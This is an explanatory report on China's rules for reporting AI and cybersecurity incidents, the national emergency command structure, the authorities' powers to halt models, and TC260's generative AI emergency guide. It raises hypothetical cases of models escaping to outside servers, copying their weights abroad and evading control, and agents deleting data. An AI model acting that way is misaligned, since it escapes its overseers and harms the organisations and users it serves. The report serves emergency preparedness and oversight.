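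A single report to the CAC might satisfy several of these duties towards the authorities, since the data security and personal information laws are among the Measures' legal bases, but it can't replace the notice to users. Some industries have their own rules, and Zhong Lun gives securities firms and medical institutions as examples. MIIT's trial plan adds a separate response system for data security incidents. An operator that suspects a crime must also report it to the police promptly. The separate 24-hour duty under the Network Data Security Management Regulations may apply to vulnerabilities that have not yet caused harm.

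### An incident hour by hour

Suppose a chatbot company with no connection to critical infrastructure finds at 9:00 that strangers have copied 12 million users' records from an open database. A leak of this size is a major incident.

- **Tuesday, 9:00.** An engineer notices the leak and the four hours begin. The company has to start its emergency plan immediately, so it closes the database and saves the access logs.
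- **About 10:30.** The company has a rough count of the victims and grades the incident as major. The form asks only for a preliminary level, so it needn't wait for an exact figure.
- **About 11:00.** It reports the suspected theft to the police. The law sets no hour for this, but the company has little reason to wait.
- **13:00.** This is the latest time for the first report to the provincial branch of the CAC. The company can leave out the cause if it is still unknown.
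- **14:00.** If the report arrived at 13:00, this is the latest time for the provincial branch to inform the national CAC. The branch also informs other departments in the province.
- **Tuesday afternoon.** The company begins to notify users, with advice such as changing their passwords.
- **Wednesday, 13:00.** The remaining items are due on CBL's reading of the Measures.
- **Friday, 13:00.** The 72 hours on the official form run out.
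- **The following weeks.** The company reports new developments, such as the arrest of a suspect or the sale of the records online. Once it has finished handling the incident, it has 30 days for the closing report.

If critical infrastructure had been involved, the sector regulator and the police would have had to be notified by 10:00, and the CAC and the MPS by 10:30.

The timetable is realistic for a data leak, where the company can count records and identify the open database within a morning. It is harder to meet when an AI agent has been altering files for weeks, because staff may need days to find out what it changed. The rule allowing a short first report helps, but the company still has to decide within four hours whether the damage is at least relatively large.

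### Penalties and leniency

The Measures set no fines themselves and refer to other laws. The main one is the Cybersecurity Law, whose Article 61 punishes operators that neglect their security duties, including the duty to report. The 2025 amendment raised the fines. The table compares the old text with the new. The old text is quoted in the Beijing police's scale of penalties, and the new text appears in 新华网's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026), a police notice about two companies with poor security. The figures for serious harm come from JETRO's report.

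| Result of the violation | Old fines | Fines since 1 January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No harm | None, only a warning and an order to correct | Warning and order to correct, with an optional fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan |
| Harm to cybersecurity, or refusal to correct | Organisation: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Manager in charge: 5,000 to 50,000 yuan | Organisation: 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Managers and other staff directly responsible: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each |
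| Serious harm, such as a very large data leak | No higher level for ordinary operators | Organisation: up to 10 million yuan. Individuals: up to 1 million yuan |

Under the old law, a company that hid an incident without making it worse risked only a warning at first. Under the new law, the authorities "may" fine it straight away, but both companies in 新华网's notice received only warnings. JETRO's report overstates this in saying that every violation leads to a fine.

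Article 10 of the Measures provides for heavier punishment when a reporting failure has serious consequences. In Chinese law, this means a penalty towards the upper end of the legal range, so the Measures don't raise the maximum. Officials who fail to follow the reporting rules are also accountable.

A 50,000 yuan fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the data laws allow heavier penalties. Under the Data Security Law, the fine for failing to report a data security incident is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If there are serious consequences, such as a large leak, it rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, and the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence. According to Zhong Lun, if the breach also violates the Personal Information Protection Law, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover, and the authorities can bar responsible individuals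 from senior posts. These higher fines apply only when data is involved, so a laboratory that concealed a dangerous act by its model, with no leak and no serious damage to a network, would probably face only the smaller fines.

Operators can also receive leniency under Article 11 of the Measures, but only if they meet all four of its conditions, which include taking reasonable precautions and reporting on time. Even then, the authorities decide whether to grant it.

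The amended Cybersecurity Law gives companies a second way to reduce or avoid a penalty, because its Article 73 refers to the general rules on administrative penalties. Under these rules, the authorities must be more lenient with a company that removes or reduces the harm on its own initiative, or that confesses a violation they didn't know about. They must waive the penalty for a minor violation that the company corrected promptly and that did no harm. An incident report often reveals the poor security that made the incident possible, so without some prospect of leniency, a company with weak safeguards would have a reason not to report.

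### Enforcement since November 2025

The authorities have punished operators for not reporting incidents, but in the published cases the operators had other failings too. Xinhua carried ten cases that the CAC released on 15 September 2026. In one, a Shanghai electronics company had used a weak administrator password on its website since 2020. In April 2026 attackers planted code on the website, and searches for the site began to return illegal content. The company was slow to start its emergency plan and to report the incident, and the local CAC office fined it an undisclosed sum.

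Two days later the MPS published its own list, *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026). In January, criminals had used a text message system at a credit centre in Nanchang to send more than 140,000 gambling advertisements to over 70,000 phone numbers. The centre neither started its emergency plan nor reported the incident, and the police punished both the centre and the manager in charge.

The Nanchang incident looks too small to require a report under the Measures. The messages reached fewer people than the threshold of 100,000, and unwanted messages hardly disrupt daily life the way a power cut does. The police may have relied on the guidelines' open criterion, or they may believe that the Cybersecurity Law requires reports even of general incidents. The ministry doesn't explain which. In their notice of 31 October, the police also urge companies to report any data leak or intrusion to the local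 police at once, without mentioning a minimum size. An AI company that doesn't report a general incident may therefore comply with the Measures and still get into trouble with the police.

None of these cases involves an AI company that failed to report an incident. Two of the CAC's ten cases concern AI services, but neither is about reporting. A Sichuan company's chatbot and image generator lacked the required labels and a proper security assessment, and the authorities took the service offline. A Jiangsu company received a warning for reselling access to several large models without an assessment. There may be unpublished cases of failure to report, since the MPS counts 38,000 administrative cases over neglected security and data duties in its 2026 campaign but describes only a few.

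## Who takes command under the national emergency plans

In a serious emergency, China's provincial authorities normally take command, and the central government steps in if the province can't cope or the emergency is of national importance. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents. No published national plan names a lead agency for AI emergencies, so command would depend on how officials classified the event.

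### The general system

The legislature revised the Emergency Response Law in June 2024, effective 1 November 2024. The law binds governments, companies and individuals. AI appears in it once, in Article 56, as a technology the state should use in emergency response.

The law defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and requires emergency measures. Unlike a cybersecurity incident, an emergency need not have caused any harm yet. If a model escaped to an outside server, officials could therefore treat the escape as an emergency because of what the model might do next.

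Article 60 also requires anyone who discovers an emergency, or abnormal signs that one may occur, to immediately tell the local government, the responsible department or a designated specialist body. An AI company could therefore have to report a dangerous near miss that the Reporting Measures don't cover. But the law sets no specific fine for a company that doesn't report, and the company could argue that it saw no sign of serious harm to society.

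The law divides emergency work into four phases:

1. **Prevention and preparation.** Governments write emergency plans, register hazards and hold drills. Every organisation has to look for hazards on its own premises and remove them.
2. **Monitoring and warning.** Governments collect and share information. If an emergency is likely, they issue a red, orange, yellow or blue warning, with red the most serious.
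3. **Response and rescue.** The government in charge activates a response at one of four levels. It has to state the level, the expected duration and the measures it will take.
4. **Recovery.** The government ends the response, restores public services, investigates the cause and reports to the next level up.

### Which class an AI incident falls into

The law has four classes of emergency, and AI incidents are not one of them. The National Emergency Plan gives examples of each class and names the central departments that coordinate the response.

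| Class | Examples in the plan | Central department named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural disasters | Floods, earthquakes, forest fires | MEM |
| Accident disasters | Industrial and transport accidents, pollution, incidents of cybersecurity, network data security and information security | MEM for workplace accidents, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment for pollution, the CAC for the three kinds of digital incident |
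| Public health incidents | Epidemics, mass poisoning, unsafe food and drugs | National Health Commission |
| Social safety incidents | Crime, terrorism, mass protests, financial disruption | MPS, for major incidents |

An AI incident that damaged computer systems would most naturally be classed as an accident disaster, like a mine explosion. The CAC, which the plan refers to by its Party name, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, would coordinate the response. An epidemic started with the help of a model would be a public health incident, and a terrorist attack planned with one would be a social safety incident. The plan states that emergencies of different classes can occur together or trigger one another, and it leaves the analysis of each case to officials.

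The classification also affects the authorities' powers. The colour-coded warnings apply only to the first three classes, and social safety incidents have their own grading rules and list of emergency measures. Officials might have to choose a class before they know whether a person or the model itself caused the damage.

### What the National Emergency Plan contains on AI

The plan mentions AI security only once, as one of many subjects to monitor. That passage requires local authorities and departments to improve their monitoring networks and pool information so that they can find early signs of an emergency and propose warnings and countermeasures.

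The plan doesn't define "AI security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the term could cover accidents and loss of control as well as attacks on AI systems. The section also doesn't assign this monitoring to a particular department.

AI is also missing from the list of lead departments. Xinhua published the plan's "main contents" without an annex that might divide the work further. The plan leaves detailed responsibilities to special plans for particular kinds of emergency, so the government could name a lead department for AI incidents by issuing a special plan for them. Until it does, the CAC has the best claim to lead when an AI incident affects networks or data, but a much weaker claim when the harm is purely physical or medical.

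### When the centre takes over

The plan assigns command by severity. In principle, the provincial Party committee and government command the response to major and particularly major emergencies. City authorities do so for relatively large ones and county authorities for general ones. If an emergency exceeds their capacity, the next level up provides support or takes over.

A particularly major emergency also involves the Party leadership and the State Council, which decide how to respond and can set up a national headquarters if needed. They choose its head, and its members come from the relevant Party, government and military departments and from the local leadership. They can also send a working group or open a forward command post near the scene. Under Article 20 of the Emergency Response Law, a headquarters' orders have the same legal effect as those of the government that created it.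 In an AI emergency, a headquarters could therefore combine the CAC's technical knowledge with powers that the law gives to governments.

A leading AI company may have its offices in one province and its computers in another. If a Beijing laboratory lost control of a model running in a data centre in Guizhou, Beijing and Guizhou would have to respond jointly or leave command to the central government, their common superior. For the same reason, a national headquarters would probably take command if a model spread quickly across the country, even if the damage in each province was small.

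Two other provisions suit frontier AI well, although they weren't written for it. Officials must immediately report any event that may develop into a major or particularly major emergency, whatever its current grade. They should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous. An escaped model that had caused little measurable damage could therefore receive a strong response, if someone in authority understood the danger.

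### The Cybersecurity Emergency Plan, step by step

The Cybersecurity Emergency Plan of 2017 applies these principles to computer networks. The CAC sent it to governments at all levels in early January 2017 and published it on 27 June, according to USITO's *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*. The plan is for government bodies and contains no fines of its own and no mention of AI.

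According to China Daily's summary, the plan covers malicious programs, network attacks, damage to information, harmful content, equipment failures, disasters and other cases. As under the Reporting Measures, the cause needn't be an attack. Harmful content may be handled separately, since Cangxi county's 2023 plan, which is based on the national plan, leaves it to another plan. If a chatbot spread false rumours about a bank run, officials might use a procedure for controlling online information instead of the ordinary cybersecurity response.

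The plan has four warning colours and four response levels, and each pair corresponds to one grade of incident.

| Grade of incident | Warning | Who issues the warning | Response | Who leads the response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particularly major | Red | The CAC's emergency office | Level I | A national headquarters |
| Major | Orange | The province or central department | Level II | The province or department, which also decides to start it |
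| Relatively large | Yellow | The province or central department | Level III | The local authority or department, under its own plan |
| General | Blue | The province or central department | Level IV | The local authority or department, under its own plan |

The National Cybersecurity Emergency Office, part of the CAC, receives reports of major and particularly major incidents and coordinates between provinces and departments. It also issues warnings of every colour when a threat concerns several provinces, departments or industries. A warning can come before any damage. For example, if Chinese companies were all using an AI coding tool with a dangerous flaw, the office could warn them before anyone exploited it.

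At Level I, a national headquarters takes over and the emergency office handles its daily business. The plan doesn't specify who declares this level. Presumably the office would propose it and the Party leadership and the State Council would decide, since they set up national headquarters under the 2025 plan. The 2017 plan doesn't fix the headquarters' membership, so the general rule about central departments and local leaders would probably apply. Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) reports that serious incidents also lead to 24-hour monitoring and coordination among several departments.

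At Level II, the province or department keeps the emergency office informed and can ask it for help from other regions or from national technical teams. The province or department also decides when to end a Level II response, while ending a Level I response requires the headquarters' approval.

MIIT, the MPS and the state secrets administration each deal with incidents in their own field. CNCERT gives technical support and doesn't command ministries or provinces.

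The boundary between the CAC and the police is less clear in practice. DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) describes a "core tension" between the system built on the Cybersecurity Law and an older scheme, under which the MPS ranks networks by sensitivity and sets security requirements for each rank. In an AI emergency, the police might know a laboratory's systems through the older scheme, while the CAC might know its public services. If the cause might be criminal, both would have good reason to want the same logs.

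### Whether the 2017 plan is still current

The national cybersecurity plan appears to be still in force. In March 2025, after the release of the new National Emergency Plan, a college in Guilin issued its own cybersecurity plan and cited the national one as a basis. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the education authorities had not yet received a replacement.

Revising the 2017 plan would make sense. It still refers to the Party's leading group on cybersecurity, which became a commission in 2018. It also grades incidents in words, while the Reporting Measures use numbers. In Cangxi's version, an incident can count as particularly major if important systems suffer particularly serious losses and large parts of them stop working. Under the newer reporting guidelines, a long enough outage would be sufficient. The company reporting an incident and the officials starting the response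 could therefore grade it differently.

### How provinces and cities fit in

Provinces have their own cybersecurity plans, and cities and counties base theirs on the provincial ones. For example, the plan for Cangxi, a county in Sichuan, lists both the national and the provincial plan among its sources. The 2017 national plan required provinces to upgrade their networks and build teams of experts, according to The Star's *China rolls out national cyber threat response plan* (2017).

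Local plans give more detail about command. Under the Shanghai Municipality (2019) plan, leaders of the city's Cyberspace Affairs Commission choose the commander-in-chief of the municipal headquarters. The other members come from the relevant departments and organisations, and the headquarters commands specialist teams. The commission's office, the city's counterpart to the CAC, plans and coordinates the response. A Shanghai AI company would probably deal with this office first, even if the city's mayor or Party secretary later became involved.

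Local plans also differ from the national one. The plan for Guangyuan, the city that administers Cangxi, has sections for only three response levels. A laboratory with data centres in several provinces can't assume that "Level III" means the same thing in each of them.

### MIIT's plans for the internet and industry

MIIT has its own plan for emergencies on the public internet, which took effect on 14 November 2017 and which China Justice Observer's *Contingency Plans on Public Internet Safety Emergency* lists as valid. It implements the CAC's plan in the telecoms and internet sector and doesn't mention AI. According to CMS Law-Now's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents* (2017), an emergency office under CAC and MIIT leadership coordinates the other authorities. The most serious of the plan's four grades covers events such as a nationwide loss of internet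 access or a failure in the system that directs users to ".cn" addresses. An AI-driven attack could cause such an event, but an ordinary failure of an AI service would be far too small to qualify.

The second plan, MIIT's trial plan for data security incidents, is more relevant to AI companies. It applies when data in the industrial, telecoms or radio sectors is altered, destroyed, leaked, stolen or misused. The plan doesn't mention AI, but the theft of a software company's model weights would fit the definition. MIIT can summon or penalise companies that don't follow the plan, within the limits of existing law.

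The plan sits under the national mechanism for coordinating data security. Within MIIT, a leading group on cybersecurity has overall command, and the ministry's cybersecurity bureau runs the daily work. The response levels work as follows:

| Response | Who starts it | Who commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level I | The national coordination mechanism decides or MIIT's leading group approves | MIIT's data security mechanism |
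| Level II | MIIT's data security mechanism | The same body |
| Level III | The local industry or telecoms regulator | The same regulator |
| Level IV | The company handles the incident itself | The company |

At Level I, the company's legal representative or chief executive must personally lead a task force. MIIT holds an emergency meeting and considers whether to inspect the company on site. After a major or particularly major incident, the company must send the local regulator a report on causes, losses and lessons within five working days of the end of the response. The plan doesn't apply to military data, state secrets or the defence industry.

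The two systems can grade the same event differently. If an agent destroyed industrial data and caused a direct loss of 200 million yuan, the incident would be particularly major under the CAC's reporting guidelines, where the threshold is 100 million. MIIT's threshold is 1 billion, so the event would be only major under its plan. The CAC might then call for a national headquarters while MIIT prepared for a Level II response. MIIT's plan requires the ministry to cooperate with other departments but has no rule for resolving such a difference.

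MIIT also has a 2017 guide on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories and power stations. If an AI agent tampered with such a system, the company running it would have to act immediately to limit the damage. MIIT would supervise the response, and could arrange technical support or send a team to direct the response on site. The guide is written for industrial companies and their regulators, and doesn't require the AI developer to take part.

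### What the authorities can order

The emergency plans organise government bodies, but the government's powers over companies come mostly from laws. As the Chinese law firm Guantao explains, Article 57 of the original Cybersecurity Law applies the Emergency Response Law, the Work Safety Law and similar statutes to emergencies and workplace accidents caused by cybersecurity incidents. The authorities can therefore use their general emergency powers after an AI accident on a network, even though the provisions granting those powers don't mention AI or computing clusters.

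The table lists the main powers. Article numbers for the Cybersecurity Law are the original ones, as given in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The 2025 amendment changed the numbering.

| Power | Legal basis | Who can use it | Does it reach an internal computing cluster? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Require technical measures to stop the harm | Cybersecurity Law, Article 55 | Authorities responding to a cybersecurity incident | Yes, because a private network is also a network |
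| Ban the use of equipment or suspend business activities | Emergency Response Law, Article 73 | The government leading the response | Probably yes, under the general wording |
| Control equipment and electricity in a particular area | Emergency Response Law, Article 74 | The government handling a social safety incident | Probably yes |
| Restrict network communications in a particular area | Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | The authorities, if the State Council decides or approves | Yes, for its outside connections |
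| Requisition equipment and premises | Emergency Response Law, Articles 12 and 76 | Governments and their departments | Yes, with compensation |
| Demand information | Emergency Response Law, Article 83 | Governments and their departments, from county level up | Yes, for information such as logs |

Article 73 is the broadest legal basis for switching off a model. After an accident disaster, the government leading the response can prohibit or restrict the use of equipment and suspend production or business that might make the harm worse. A computing cluster is equipment in the ordinary sense of the word, and the article makes no exception for research or unreleased products. The government could therefore use Article 73 to stop an internal training run, even though China's rules on generative AI mostly don't cover internal research.

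The power belongs to the government in charge, so the CAC would need that government or a headquarters to issue the order. If it acted alone, the CAC could more easily rely on Article 55 of the Cybersecurity Law to require the laboratory to remove the danger, for example by isolating the servers.

Article 73 applies once an emergency has occurred, so it is also uncertain whether the authorities could use it earlier. If a laboratory's tests suggested that its next model might escape, they would have to argue that the danger already counted as an emergency. They could instead issue a warning, which allows them to close vulnerable sites and take other protective measures permitted by law. The National Emergency Plan also mentions stopping work and production during a warning, where the law allows it. These provisions give officials some room to act early, although no article expressly lets them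 halt a training run because of a model's capabilities.

Article 58 allows the authorities to restrict communications across a whole area only when this is needed to protect national security and public order and to handle a major social safety incident. An accidental loss of control would therefore fit poorly if officials classed it as an accident disaster, however dangerous the model was. The authorities could still use Article 55 to require a single laboratory to disconnect its cluster.

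MIIT has a more targeted instrument for threats already on the public internet. Its 2017 measures cover malicious programs and the addresses and domains used in attacks. MIIT sent the measures to telecoms operators, domain registrars, internet companies and CNCERT, all of which can help find or block an attacker's servers. If a rogue agent had rented machines from several providers, acting against those machines' addresses might be more useful than switching off the original cluster.

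Governments can requisition equipment, facilities, premises and other goods they need for the response. For instance, a province could requisition a cloud company's servers to analyse malicious code. Governments must return the property afterwards and pay fair compensation if it was used, damaged or lost. Under Article 73, the government in charge can also require people with special skills to help, which could include engineers from a rival laboratory.

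Article 83 requires companies and individuals to provide information that officials need for the response, unless another law provides otherwise. Officials may ask only for what is necessary and must keep it confidential. They could demand an agent's activity logs, a list of its access rights and the location of every known copy. Their power to demand the model weights is less clear, because a copy would create a new security risk and officials could often examine the model on the company's own machines.

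In a major or particularly major emergency that kills many people or has a large effect on society, the provincial authorities or the lead central department release the official account. If the national authorities take over, their headquarters releases it, or the Party's propaganda department and the lead department release it together. The first press conference should normally take place within 24 hours.

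Under the Emergency Response Law, anyone who fabricates and spreads false information about an emergency, or spreads it knowing it is false, receives a warning and an order to correct it. If the consequences are serious, the authorities can suspend the offender's business or revoke its licence. The law doesn't ban a company from publishing accurate information about its own accident, but a company would probably wait for official approval before contradicting the government's account.

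### Limits and penalties

Emergency measures must be proportionate. When several measures would work, Article 10 requires officials to choose the one that best protects the rights of people and organisations, so disconnecting one model would usually be preferable to closing a data centre that also serves hospitals. Once the threat is under control, the government must end the response and stop the emergency measures.

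If a company disobeys an emergency order, the authorities first order it to comply, then impose an administrative penalty if its refusal has serious consequences. The rules on poor preparation are stricter. If a company's failure to take the required precautions leads to an emergency at the relatively large level or above, the authorities can suspend its business, revoke its permits and fine it between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in particularly serious cases. If another law provides for a heavier penalty, that penalty applies.

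If ordinary emergency measures can't contain a particularly major emergency, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress or the State Council can declare a state of emergency under the constitution and other laws. The measures allowed would then depend on existing law or on new rules from the Standing Committee. An AI incident could in principle meet this test, since Article 103 covers grave threats to life, national security, public safety or social order, whatever their cause.

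## What providers of generative AI and agents must do in an emergency

A company that offers generative AI to the public in China must stop illegal output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. These duties are binding because they come from a departmental measure, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. TC260's emergency guide covers many more kinds of accident but is voluntary. The government's 2026 policy on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, mostly states aims.

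### The binding duties on generative AI

Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it. The provider must also correct the fault, for instance by training the model further, and report to the responsible authorities. If a chatbot began to praise a terrorist group, the company would have to block those answers, fix the model and inform the authorities, probably the local branch of the CAC.

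Article 14 also applies when a provider discovers someone using its service for illegal activities. The provider must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or ending the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report the case.

The Interim Measures focus on content because they reflect the products and concerns of 2023, when generative AI mostly meant chatbots and image generators. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or false and harmful. In its answers to reporters about the Interim Measures, the CAC listed false information, violations of personal data rights, data security and bias as the problems that had arisen. An agent that deletes a customer's files may produce no illegal content, so the company might have nothing to report under Article 14, although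 it might have to report the incident under the Reporting Measures.

The rule on illegal users is more useful in the gravest cases of misuse. If a provider discovered that a user was trying to make a biological weapon with its chatbot, it would have to act against the user and report the activity, even though a biological attack planned with a chatbot is not a cybersecurity incident. But the rule applies only once the provider has discovered the activity, and it sets no deadline in hours and names no particular authority to receive the report.

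The Interim Measures also leave out much of what a frontier laboratory does. Article 2 limits them to services for the public in China and exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory that discovered dangerous output from an unreleased model would therefore have no duty under Article 14.

The authorities penalise violations under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws where those laws set a penalty. Otherwise, they can warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

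### What a company prepares before launch

A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, adds some preparation for emergencies. The official text lists CNCERT among the drafters (SAMR, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, 2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers should have plans for managing security emergencies and a way to respond quickly when one begins. Before release, they should also have documents on their training data and a sound plan for monitoring the service, and test the model against 31 risks, including illegal content, discrimination and unreliable service.

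Although the standard is voluntary, the security assessment required for registration gives companies good reason to have an emergency plan, at least on paper. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds it unclear how far companies will follow such standards as they rush to develop new models.

TC260's Generative AI Emergency Guidelines give more detail on what an emergency plan should contain. TC260 adopted the guide on 15 September 2025 to help carry out the Interim Measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The guide is for providers and the departments that respond to incidents. The public could comment on the draft only from 18 to 31 December 2024.

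### Three types of incident or ten

Descriptions of the guide differ on how many types of incident it covers. Concordia AI describes three:

- Content incidents involve harmful or illegal information, including answers that share techniques for hacking or data theft.
- Data incidents include leaks, altered data and data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in the data a model learns from.
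- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model and denial of service, in which attackers overload a service until it fails.

Zhang and colleagues count ten categories of incident, as does MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), while Concordia describes three. The difference probably comes from the guide's wording. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the guide sorts incidents into the three types "among others", following section 5.1 of GB/T 20986-2023, the general standard on classifying cybersecurity incidents. That standard's ten categories are Concordia's three plus malicious programs, equipment failures, operations that break the rules, latent security risks, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and other incidents. Both counts are reasonable, since Concordia describes the types most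 specific to generative AI and Zhang and colleagues count the whole list.

The longer list includes accidents that involve no attacker, such as a data-centre fire that takes a chatbot offline or an engineer deleting the wrong files. A company could also record an agent's unexpected actions as abnormal behaviour or as an "other" incident, but neither category was designed for a model that evades human control.

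### The guide's four severity levels

A company grades an incident by the importance of the service or data affected, the loss to the business and the harm to society. Level 1 is the most serious.

An example Concordia gives of a Level 1 (especially major) incident is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. For Level 2 (major), it gives the example of a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Level 3 covers significant incidents and Level 4 covers general ones. If a chatbot gave a few dozen users the wrong opening hours for a clinic, the incident would presumably be Level 4 at most, but wrong doses for a common medicine could be much more serious.

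The December 2024 draft also contained case studies, according to Werner (2024) in *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, a post on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI. One covered misleading AI-generated medical information, and others covered discriminatory content and false information. Werner adds that a manipulated model or harmful output could reach the top level if it disrupted public safety.

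### The guide phase by phase

The guide has four phases, adapted from China's general emergency system. Suppose a chatbot starts telling users that the tap water in Wuhan is poisoned, because someone has planted false articles in the sources it searches.

**Preparation.** TC260 wants providers to have a response strategy, detailed plans and separate measures for different types and levels of incident. Providers would appoint an incident response team, train it and hold drills. They would also decide in advance who may take the chatbot offline outside working hours, and who calls whom if the situation gets worse. According to LexisNexis, the detailed management measures follow an existing standard, GB/T 20985.1-2017, so a company with an ordinary cybersecurity plan can extend it rather than write a new one.

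Technical preparation includes a knowledge base of known risks, libraries of banned keywords, test questions that staff update regularly, and secure system settings. The company would also arrange outside help. In the Wuhan case, the most useful tool would block a single topic without shutting down the whole service.

**Monitoring and early warning.** The company monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters (weights), as well as system traffic, in real time with automatic alerts. Inputs can reveal attempts to get past the safeguards, and unexpected changes in the parameters can reveal tampering. Unusual traffic may mean an attacker is copying data.

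In the Wuhan case, a keyword library might miss the problem because "water" and "Wuhan" are harmless words. A sudden rise in nearly identical answers about poisoning would be a better signal, and users might complain before either method detects the problem.

**Response.** The team assesses the incident, activates the plan, investigates, contains the damage and restores the service. In this case, the level would depend mostly on the harm to society. If only 50 people had seen the answers, the company might choose Level 4, but if residents were already panic-buying bottled water, Level 2 or even Level 1 would fit better.

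The team could then block the topic or suspend the chatbot while it found and removed the planted articles. If the false claim had also entered the model's training data, the company might have to retrain the model, which could take days or weeks, and filter its answers in the meantime. Before restoring the full service, staff would ask the chatbot the same questions again.

According to Digital Policy Alert, providers must report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately, and less serious ones through routine reporting. In a serious case, the company therefore shouldn't wait to find the planted articles before contacting the authorities.

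Routine reporting may also make Article 14 of the Interim Measures easier to follow. The article sets no minimum severity for reports, so read literally, it requires a provider to report even one illegal answer. A popular chatbot may hold millions of conversations a day, and a separate report for each illegal answer would be of little use. A regular summary of minor cases would be more sensible, though the guide can't oblige the CAC to accept one.

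**Review and improvement.** Afterwards, the company audits its response, runs simulation exercises and updates its plans and training. After the Wuhan incident, it would try to find out why the alert came late, add similar false articles to its tests and check more carefully which websites the chatbot searches. Concordia also mentions sharing knowledge, which would help if other companies' chatbots used the same sources.

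### When the two severity scales disagree

A company may have to grade the same event under both TC260's guide and the CAC's Reporting Measures. Both scales have four levels and treat the top three as serious, but an event's grade can differ between them.

| | Generative AI Emergency Guidelines | Reporting Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding on network operators |
| Basis for the level | Importance of the service or data, business loss, harm to society | Mostly numerical thresholds, with an open criterion |
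| Reports on the top three levels | Immediately | Within one, two or four hours, depending on the route |
| Reports on the lowest level | Routinely | Not required, on the better reading |
| Harmful chatbot output without a hack | A content incident | No specific threshold, and possibly no cybersecurity incident at all |

For example, a leak of two million people's medical records could be a "major" incident under the guide, as a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Under the Reporting Measures it would be only "relatively large", unless another criterion gave a higher level, because the threshold for a major leak is 10 million people. The company would have to report it at either level. The lower level could still delay the report to national authorities, because the one-hour deadline for passing on reports covers only the top two levels.

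If the Reporting Measures and TC260's practice guides conflict, the Measures govern because only they are binding. The foreword to a January 2026 TC260 draft guide on AI applications describes the series as technical documents that spread knowledge of standards and offer practical guidance. A company that must file a four-hour report under the Measures must do so even if TC260's guide puts the incident at Level 4.

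If an incident's level is higher under the guide than under the Measures, the company should use the guide's level for its internal response but put the Measures' level on the CAC's form. It can explain the difference on the form, which may lead officials to apply the open criterion. Large-scale misinformation from a chatbot that nobody had hacked might be Level 1 under the guide and still not meet the Measures' definition of an incident. The company would then probably have to report it under Article 14 of the Interim Measures instead, because the banned content includes false and harmful information.

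### What the guide leaves out

According to Concordia's reading, the guide leaves out dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons, as well as loss of control. The guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly. Its example about hacking techniques appears under content security and concerns what a chatbot tells a user, so it doesn't fit an agent that carries out an attack itself.

Concordia still considers the guide useful for more serious incidents, because it makes companies build response teams, procedures and reporting channels that they could later use for frontier risks. The argument is fairly persuasive as far as organisation is concerned. A company that has practised taking a chatbot offline will lose less time if it has to disconnect a dangerous agent, and its staff will already know who to call at the CAC.

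The technical measures would be less useful in a loss of control. A library of banned keywords won't detect an agent that is copying its weights to a foreign server, and neither suspending the public service nor retraining the original model would affect a copy already running there. The guide is also written for providers' services, while a loss of control might begin with a model that only the laboratory's own engineers use.

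Zhang and colleagues propose measures for the response phase that would fit such cases better. A company would restrict internal as well as public access to a critically dangerous model. Firms that rent out computing power would monitor their clusters for signs that an AI system was copying itself, and could cut off the hardware it needed.

Zhang and colleagues' main proposal is that developers adopt frontier safety policies before an emergency happens. They compare this to building houses that resist fire instead of only adding fire escapes. A frontier safety policy is a written commitment to take particular precautions once a model reaches a particular level of dangerous ability. For example, a developer might promise to protect a model's weights more strictly once the model could give substantial help with a biological weapon. The CAC could require such a policy, and tests for catastrophic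 risks, before it registers a model.

China has some precedent for this. A February 2024 draft of the basic security requirements told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, and mentioned self-replicating AI, malware and biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TC260 return to these concerns in a new standard. They concede that frontier safety policies mainly help with risks that developers can foresee and test for, and depend on the quality of the tests and on companies keeping their promises.

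### The 2026 policy on AI agents

An agent can do damage without producing any illegal content. Chinese authorities faced this problem in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. In March, according to Zhang and colleagues, CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete e-mails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. A state-backed industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any risky activity as soon as they found it.

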